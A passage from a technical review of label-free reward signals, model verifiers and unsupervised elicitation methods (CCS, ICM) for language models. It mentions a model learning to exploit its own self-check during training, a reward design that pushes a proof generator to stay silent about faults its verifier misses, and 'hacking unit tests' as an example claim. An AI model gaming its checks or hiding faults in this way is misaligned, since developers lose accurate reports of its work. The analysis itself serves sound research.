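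This indicator, as the paper defines it, needs ground-truth labels, although the paper says it doesn't. A reward counts as correct if it equals the reward that the true answer would have given, and checking this requires an answer key. Developers could perhaps use a label-free sign of collapse instead, but the reported results are for the version that uses labels.

### Do the remedies add independent evidence?

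Researchers have proposed many ways to make these rewards more reliable. One way to test each proposal is to check whether it could detect a wrong answer that the model gives often and confidently.

Stricter voting rules can't catch a mistake that nearly all samples share. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and also marks some answers as probably wrong. This should reduce noise when the votes are scattered, but a shared mistake produces a strong consensus, so the rule rewards it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

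*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning. It sorts the steps of a solution into groups of similar steps and maps the moves between groups as a network. The reward is higher when neighbouring groups are well connected and the paths between groups are short. Earlier studies had linked this kind of structure to accuracy, but a well-organised argument can still reach a false conclusion.

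SARL raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5 to 72.2 percent. Training with EMPO raised it to 71.5, with TTRL to 71.1, and with the answer key to 71.7. Because such different signals gave nearly the same result, most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had.

Running code does bring in outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote each round. It uses tool checks to correct the vote. For the equation above, substituting the leading answer, −1, for x gives 14 instead of 8, which is enough to reject it. But running code can't settle what an ambiguous question means, as in the carriage problem.

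He and colleagues tested an approach in between, in which the model checks its own work against explicit rules. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 4 and 6 can make 21 as 6 × 4 − 3. Checking an expression is easy even when finding one is hard. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression obeyed the rules, and that judgment determined the reward.

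This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, and then recovered to more than half. An instruction-trained version of the model started above 60 percent accuracy and finished above 80. The base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the reward came from the model's verdicts, because the paper also mentions computing scores with a ground-truth function. It plots the verdicts and the true scores separately, which suggests that the verdicts were the reward. Either way, people had written the puzzle's rules into the prompt, and a short program could have applied them without error. The experiment shows that checking can be a better signal than agreement when the rules are explicit, but most open-ended tasks have no such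 rules.

A second model is another possible source of evidence. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward each token according to how predictable it is to a separate, frozen verifier:

$$r_t=\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where π_φ is the verifier. A token to which it gives a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69, and one to which it gives 0.01 earns −4.61. No vote is necessary, so the method also works for open-ended requests.

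Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a preference dataset with the preferences removed. Two language models then compared the trained models' replies with those the same models gave before this training. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two sets of replies were evenly matched.

| Verifier for Qwen2.5-0.5B | Win rate against the untrained model (percent) |
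|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 70.0 |

The model scored 7 points higher with the Gemma verifier than with a copy of itself, so the second model does seem to contribute something. But Gemma is also larger and instruction-trained, and the comparison doesn't separate those advantages from the benefit of a different origin.

What Gemma adds still depends on people, because instruction training teaches a model what human developers consider a good reply. It also isn't statistically independent of the model being trained, since models from different companies share many errors. If both models have learned the same misconception, the verifier will assign it a high probability and reward it, while a correct but unusual answer will score badly.

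Gorbett and Shirazi say the method could also pull a model towards the verifier's style. They saw no sign of this, but they didn't test long training runs. Intuitor's frozen scorer also seemed to work until about step 100.

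## Is a model that judges other models independent of human judgement?

Gorbett and Shirazi's verifier only measured how predictable a reply was. Many other systems ask a language model for an explicit verdict. This model judge reads an answer or a proof, often writes a critique, and then grades the answer or proof. No person marks that particular answer, so the process can look free of human judgement.

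The argument for that conclusion has three steps:

1. People grade examples or write a rubric, and a verifier learns to grade the way they would.
2. The verifier approves another model's outputs.
3. Since nobody had to check those outputs, reliable checking no longer needs human judgement.

The third step is circular because the verifier's approval is evidence that the outputs meet a standard it learned from people. If a driving-test centre replaces its examiners with a program trained on their past decisions, the centre no longer needs an examiner in the car, but the program still applies the examiners' idea of good driving. The program's approvals also can't show that it learned that idea correctly, since a program that learned to ignore missed mirror checks would pass drivers who don't check their mirrors.

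A model that judges other models can inherit a standard from humans, and this is often harmless. Under the rubric in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), for example, a proof cannot get full marks if it cites a published result without also proving it. A verifier that applies this rule is judging proofs the way its developers want, even though the rule is a convention and a journal would have a different one.

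Inherited errors are more serious. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but students often think it has a finite total because the terms shrink to zero. If the generator (the model that writes the proof) and the verifier have both learned this mistake, the generator will include it in a proof and the verifier will approve it. The verdict is wrong by the developers' own standard, but nothing in the exchange between the two models reveals the mistake.

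### Where judges get their standards

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to replace human preferences with a model's. The model criticised and revised its own replies using written principles. A model then compared pairs of replies using similar principles, and its choices served as the preference labels for harmlessness. People still exercised judgement about harm, but they did so by writing the principles instead of labelling individual replies. The model that interpreted those principles had itself been trained on human data, and human comparisons were still used to train for helpfulness.

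*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses one model as both writer and judge. The model writes several replies to a prompt, scores them against a five-point rubric, and trains to prefer its best-scoring reply to its worst. The updated model then repeats the process, so the judge can improve along with the writer. But people wrote the rubric, and the model first learned from human-written conversations and human rankings of replies.

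*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trains a judge without human preference labels. A model changes an instruction into a similar but different one and answers the changed version. That answer becomes the worse of two answers to the original instruction, and training keeps only the critiques that choose the other answer. This resembles the method of inserting errors into correct reasoning, and it provides a signal from outside the judge's own opinion. However, the "worse" answer may sometimes be just as good, and the starting model had already been post-trained using human preferences.

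Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 came to label its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a useful test case because its training relied on expert grades at first but later stopped using them. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't check.

Shao, Luo and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique that ends in a grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for a properly formatted critique is

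$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

This reward depends on the grade, not on the critique. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by zero in line 4. A verifier that wrongly flags line 9 instead and gives the proof a 0 still gets full reward.

Experts therefore also graded a set of critiques, and the researchers used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults named in a critique exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied those quality scores, so some of the improvement may reflect what it tends to score highly.

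The proof generator also had to grade its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Its reward, again leaving out the check on formatting, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_Z is high if the generator's grade for itself is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of its self-critique. A proof that the verifier grades 0 earns up to 0.24 if the generator also grades it 0, and nothing if the generator grades it 1. A proof that both grade 1 can earn the full reward of 1.

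This calculation treats the verifier's grade as correct. Suppose the verifier misses a gap in a proof and grades the proof 1. A generator that reports the gap and grades its own proof 0 earns 0.76, whereas one that grades the proof as perfect can earn 1. Training therefore discourages the generator from reporting faults that the verifier misses.

As the proofs improved, their faults became subtler and took experts longer to find. The team automated the labelling as follows:

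1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of each proof.
2. For every critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the critique stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade stand, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no critique reports a fault that stands, the proof gets 1. The remaining cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

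This process replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give a figure.

The label of 1 is the weak point because it means only that the models failed to confirm a fault. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of gap, proofs whose only faults are gaps of that kind will get full marks, and the next verifier will be trained on them as examples of good proofs.

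Experts graded the contest proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks.

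The paper's comparison of DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's verifier graded all three models, and DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score highly with that verifier.

### Do verifiers miss their own mistakes?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the same blind spots when checking answers as when giving them. Six small models that handle both images and text answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers.

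That could just mean the models are lenient with every model's answers. The researchers therefore had all six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, with the source of each answer hidden. All 122,364 verdicts should have been rejections. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

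Ordinary favouritism explains part of this, because the models also tended to prefer their own correct answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12). But in two of the six models, the preference was stronger for correct answers.

Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models retried 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers, only 8 percent of the new answers were right. About three quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The models apparently misread the image in the same way each time, so being swayed by the proposed answer wasn't the only reason they failed as judges.

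Jin and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Medical images are also an especially hard case. In a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. Large language models checking text may do much better.

The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, makes the model collect evidence that could prove an answer wrong. If the model's first answer places a shadow in the left lung and a second attempt places it in the right, the model writes a neutral question about the shadow's position. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and another step checks which of the two the observation supports.

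MirageCheck reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 39.5 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, was still only 61.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. In another test, the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds. Accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent with ordinary self-checks, while MirageCheck prevented the decline but left accuracy almost unchanged at 41.3 percent.

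The evidence that models are blind to their own errors is less clear in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier mistake.

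The researchers then tested 29 verifiers on the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 85.8, calculated as on ProcessBench. Weak verifiers did badly because they approved nearly every step. One 72-billion-parameter process reward model had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but scored 37.3 on the new problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's difficulty with its own errors resembles the pattern in the medical study, but those errors may have been harder to find, and this comparison doesn't correct for that.

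### Better generators make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined how the generator's ability affects the verifier. They tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. To compare error detection fairly, they used problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer.

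Errors by stronger generators were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same family, so shared training may explain some of this drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same overall pattern. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

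In the study, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent. The verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking, which helps little when they can't solve the problem themselves.

These models are old, and current ones would do better on the same questions. The comparison between generators still matters for any plan that uses one fixed judge to supervise a series of improving models, because the judge's error rate is measured on the earlier models' mistakes and may be far below its error rate on the later models' mistakes.

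### Why more checks stop helping

Developers often respond to an unreliable check by repeating it, as DeepSeek did with its 64 critiques. This removes errors the verifier sometimes catches, but has no effect on errors it always misses.

Suppose a generator produces 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts all the right ones. Ten of the wrong answers contain a mistake that the verifier always misses. It has a 20 percent chance of accepting each of the other 90, independently on every check. On the first check, it therefore accepts 28 wrong answers on average. If the system keeps only answers that pass every check, the results are as follows.

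| Number of checks | Wrong answers left | Share of accepted answers that are right | Share predicted if all checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 13.6 | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 10.7 | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 90.9% | 99.9997% |

The last column assumes that every wrong answer has a 28 percent chance of passing each check. This matches the verifier's average error rate and gives the right result for one check, but a badly wrong result for ten.

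Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general formula. If p is the share of answers that were right at the start, the share that is right after k checks is

$$r_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m_k}$$

where m_k is the average probability that a wrong answer passes all k checks. If the verifier always accepts a fraction b of the wrong answers, m_k never falls below b. In the example, p is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the share can never exceed 0.5/0.55, or 90.9 percent.

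Adding checks can also lower the share of right answers among those that pass if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are right peaks at 78.7 percent after five checks and falls to 62.3 percent after twenty. Few right answers pass almost every time, but a larger group of wrong answers does, so many checks remove right answers faster than they remove those wrong ones.

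The paper tests its theory only on simulated data. The size of a real blind spot is hard to measure, because a developer would need many verdicts on each of a collection of the generator's own wrong answers, and identifying those answers requires labels or some other source of truth. With five verdicts per answer, mistakes that the verifier always misses look nearly the same as mistakes it misses 97 percent of the time. Even with 64 verdicts, the verifier would miss a mistake of the second kind every time in about 14 percent of cases, if the verdicts are otherwise independent.

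Pandit and colleagues found a related limit in majority voting: combining as many as 16 quick judgements by the open model gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than using a single judgement. Letting the model reason for longer before each verdict raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, so more computation can help if it changes how the verifier examines the steps.

Han recommends adding different sources of evidence, such as tools or another family of models. Tools are probably the safer choice, because models from different developers share many of their errors.

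### Can a verifier become better than its teachers?

A verifier can still become better than the people who taught it, partly because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If experts misgrade a certain kind of step one time in ten, a model trained on thousands of their grades can learn the usual verdict and become more consistent than any of them. But if the experts share a misconception, training on more of their grades will reinforce it.

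The other reason is that checking can be easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, demonstrated this by training eight open models on statements of invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease, and testing them with questions. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it.

This kind of recognition can fail when a fact changes. After the researchers retrained the models on a new version of a fact, the models began to produce the new answer but often still accepted the old one. As a verifier, such a model could approve outdated information.

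Pandit and colleagues also offer evidence that checking steps is easier than writing them. When their three generators judged their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That is a low bar, because if 60 percent of the steps are right, a verifier that approves every step will judge 60 percent of them correctly.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) offers a more demanding test. Its method builds on the observation that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can see a reference solution. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the problem, an attempt and the reference. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to give the same verdict and feedback as the teacher. The student also earns a reward when it correctly judges whether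 the attempt is right. At test time, the student works without references.

The trained verifier guided Qwen3-8B through up to 20 rounds of revision on problems chosen because Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved them by itself. These are the results on science questions, in percent.

| Model and verifier | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with an untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
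| Qwen3-8B with the self-trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B with no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

With the trained verifier, the small model beat one about thirty times its size. In mathematics, accuracy was up to twice as high with the trained verifier as with an untrained one, although the final score on the hardest problems was still only 5.5 percent. Training the verifier on whether its verdicts were correct, without the teacher's feedback, helped much less.

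The verifier's explanations weren't always as good as its verdicts. In one problem about a watch that loses time, the generator correctly calculated that 140 hours had passed but gave the wrong final answer. The trained verifier rightly rejected the answer, but its feedback called 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is designed to catch this kind of fault, but Wu and Raghunathan found little benefit when they tried a similar approach, with GPT-5.2 grading the feedback.

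Self-trained verification doesn't need people to grade critiques, but every training problem still needs a reference solution or answer. The paper uses the same symbol for both, so it isn't clear how much worked reasoning the teacher saw. Either way, the teacher had information that the student lacked. The gains show that a model can improve at checking, and that this can help it solve problems it previously couldn't.

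Another experiment comes closer to working without references. The researchers trained the generator to revise its answers using feedback, and in one version the generator produced that feedback itself. After 20 rounds of revision, this version solved 39.4 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 43.3 percent for the version with the trained verifier and 30.4 percent for a model given only ordinary RLVR. The paper lists the self-checking version as "not using oracle solutions", but its reward still appears to come from comparing final answers with known ones.

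Neither experiment tests whether a verifier can correct its teachers. Such a test would need problems with faulty reference solutions, to see whether the verifier rejects the faulty reasoning anyway. An independent check would then have to confirm that the verifier was right. In mathematics, a proof checker could do this, but a medical image would probably require another expert or a further test on the patient.

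## Can what a pretrained model knows be drawn out without labels?

The standards for the model judges described so far came from human grades, rubrics or reference solutions. A base model is trained without these, but it learns to predict text that contains plenty of correct arithmetic, true statements and good advice. It may therefore represent whether a claim is true, even where it would write something false. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to output what it represents as true, without labels.

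On some benchmarks, drawing out a model's knowledge without labels works about as well as training on correct labels. But the methods find whichever distinction is most prominent in the model, which isn't always the one between true and false.

### Searching a model's activations for truth

A model trained to imitate text will sometimes repeat misconceptions, because people write them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by using the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps.

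1. Turn each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the biggest difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that it is true.

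If the probe gives the "Yes" statement probability p⁺ and the "No" statement p⁻, training minimises the average of

$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero.

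| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same total, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. Training can therefore find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, but it can't determine which end means "true". The same ambiguity arose with the three judges. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels for those questions.

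Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell, without labels, which end of the probe's scale means "true" and which means "false". If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The probe should therefore put that combined claim at the "false" end. They suggested this only as possible in principle, and it works only if the model's activations also represent the truth of combined claims.

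"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of six models on ten sets of questions. Its averages leave out one model because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS, a probe trained without labels, was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on labels. Another test put absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. So CCS was using information that the model's answers didn't reflect. It's less clear that the model had started to imitate falsehoods, because correct answers in the same place had a similar effect.

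### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes/no property of a question perfectly satisfies the consistency rule proposed by Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement probability 1 and the "No" statement 0 if the question contains a numeral, and does the opposite if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which statement is true.

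The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a formula as simple as the CCS probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In the first, they trained CCS probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. Many of the probes had instead learned to identify the added word, and did so every time.

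Adding "Banana" to the text is unrealistic, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice's answers to earlier questions about the topics of texts, but not her answer for the text in question. She dislikes capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

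Their results also cast doubt on how much the consistency rule contributes. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the rule and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It made much the same predictions as CCS, and in Burns and colleagues' comparison its accuracy averaged 70.1 percent, 1.1 points below that of CCS. Most of the accuracy probably comes from pairing the statements.

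Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a person's beliefs are mostly consistent too. The test with combined claims wouldn't help, since someone who accepts only one of two statements will also deny that both are true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the Alice experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

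CCS can still be useful despite this objection. On ordinary film reviews, without distracting words, the probes did find the sentiment, because it was the most prominent difference between the statements. Nothing in the loss guarantees that sentiment will be the most prominent difference.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger test of whether labels belong together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole collection of claims as true or false and asks the base model how well each label can be predicted from the others. For a set D of claims x with labels y, this mutual predictability is

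$$P(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

To compute one term, the software puts all the other claims and their labels into a prompt, adds claim i, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the label y_i. The total is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises.

As with uPRM's joint scoring, giving every item the same label can also score well. ICM therefore subtracts a count I(D) of logical contradictions, and the full score is

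$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

where α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. Their illustration has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means using a trick to get a program past its checks. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true either. Suppose the model gives every label in a set the same probability, given the other three labels. The probabilities in the table are invented.

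| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |

I(D) is 4 in the second row because the formula counts each contradictory pair once in each order. The third row reverses every label in the first and is just as consistent, so CCS could not choose between them. ICM can choose because the prompt contains the words "harmless" and "true", and the model has learned from human writing that people don't usually describe lying as harmless.

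The penalty for contradictions is small next to α. If the model gave each "true" in the second row a probability of 0.95, that row would have the highest score, −14.3. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also fixes them directly.

Trying every possible labelling is out of the question, since even 1,000 claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and repeats these steps:

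1. Pick a claim, usually an unlabelled one that is logically connected to a claim already labelled. The search can also return to old labels and correct them.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Look for contradictions that this creates, and replace the conflicting labels with the consistent combination that scores best.
4. Keep the change if U(D) goes up. If it goes down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

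The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. At the start, the search has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5, but after 1,000 rounds the chance is only about 2 percent. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of starting labels. In one test where all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

### How close ICM came to training on labels

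Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 base models on three benchmarks. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems are correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions are true (the questions target common misconceptions), and which of two replies from the Alpaca dataset is more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Base model's own answers | CCS | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on benchmark labels |
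|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

On Alpaca, the labels in the last column came from one person per item, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM's lead there means it predicts the majority's preference better than training on individual opinions does.

ICM's labels were also more useful than their accuracy suggests. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, the model learned less from them than from ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern consistent with that understanding, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

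"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tests ICM on a task at which models are better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the man's. The correct answers came from what the bloggers said about themselves. Five recruited annotators were right 60 percent of the time on the test pairs. ICM reached about 80 percent, and so did prompting the model with correct labels.

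They also built a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and that one always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Mentioning the sun isn't part of the general idea of a good poem, so the model could only learn this preference from someone who holds it.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The 5,000 pairs of outputs were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that divides the data into groups, trains a model on the current labels of all but one group, uses it to relabel that group, and repeats. They then trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but its reward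 model learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the answers, so this comparison measures their quality only indirectly.

The results for reward models were less favourable to ICM. It slightly outperformed training on thousands of human labels with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks in question. That may happen, but in this comparison ICM did better than human labels only with the weaker model.

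### How much did the search matter?

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They measured how much each simpler method closed the gap in score between the untrained model and the same model prompted with many correct labels. If those two scored 50 and 70 percent, for example, a method that scored 66 percent would have closed 80 percent of the gap.

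Showing the model two examples with random labels closed between 53 and 93 percent of the gap. The labels carry no information, so the benefit must come from showing the model the task and the form of an answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within 1 point of its accuracy with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy leveled off at about 61 percent with random labels but reached about 68 percent with correct ones.

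Most of the rest came from bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as labelled examples in the next, and from making the answers consistent, for instance by accepting only the most confident of several conflicting solutions. Together, these two additions closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap, without the search or any explicit score for mutual predictability.

This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' view that mutual predictability is the most important part of ICM. But bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on the earlier ones, so the two accounts are closer than they seem. Bootstrapping was also much faster, labelling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256.

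Shrivastava and colleagues also found reasons to discount some of the original results.

The prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space. Llama models rarely see a word after a separate space, because their vocabulary attaches the space to the front of the word. Removing the stray space raised the untrained model's accuracy a little. On the blog posts, the untrained model scored about 75 percent in these tests, compared with about 65 percent in Wen and colleagues' results. The reason for the difference is unclear, but if the higher figure is right, the model was already much more accurate than the annotators before anyone applied ICM.

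The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, which is that its consistency rule used the true labels. The rule required answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the algorithm had to call all four true or all four false. Four rival answers can hardly all be true, so the rule points to the correct labels even if the model knows nothing about the cities. The 90.9 percent on this benchmark therefore doesn't reliably show how well the method works without labels.

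They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the run finished. As with rewards for self-agreement, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop, without an answer key.

Finally, the near-tie with correct labels holds only for small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from roughly 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. They didn't test ICM at this size. They explain that a long training run teaches the model something new, whereas elicitation can only bring out what it already knows.

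### Three harder tests

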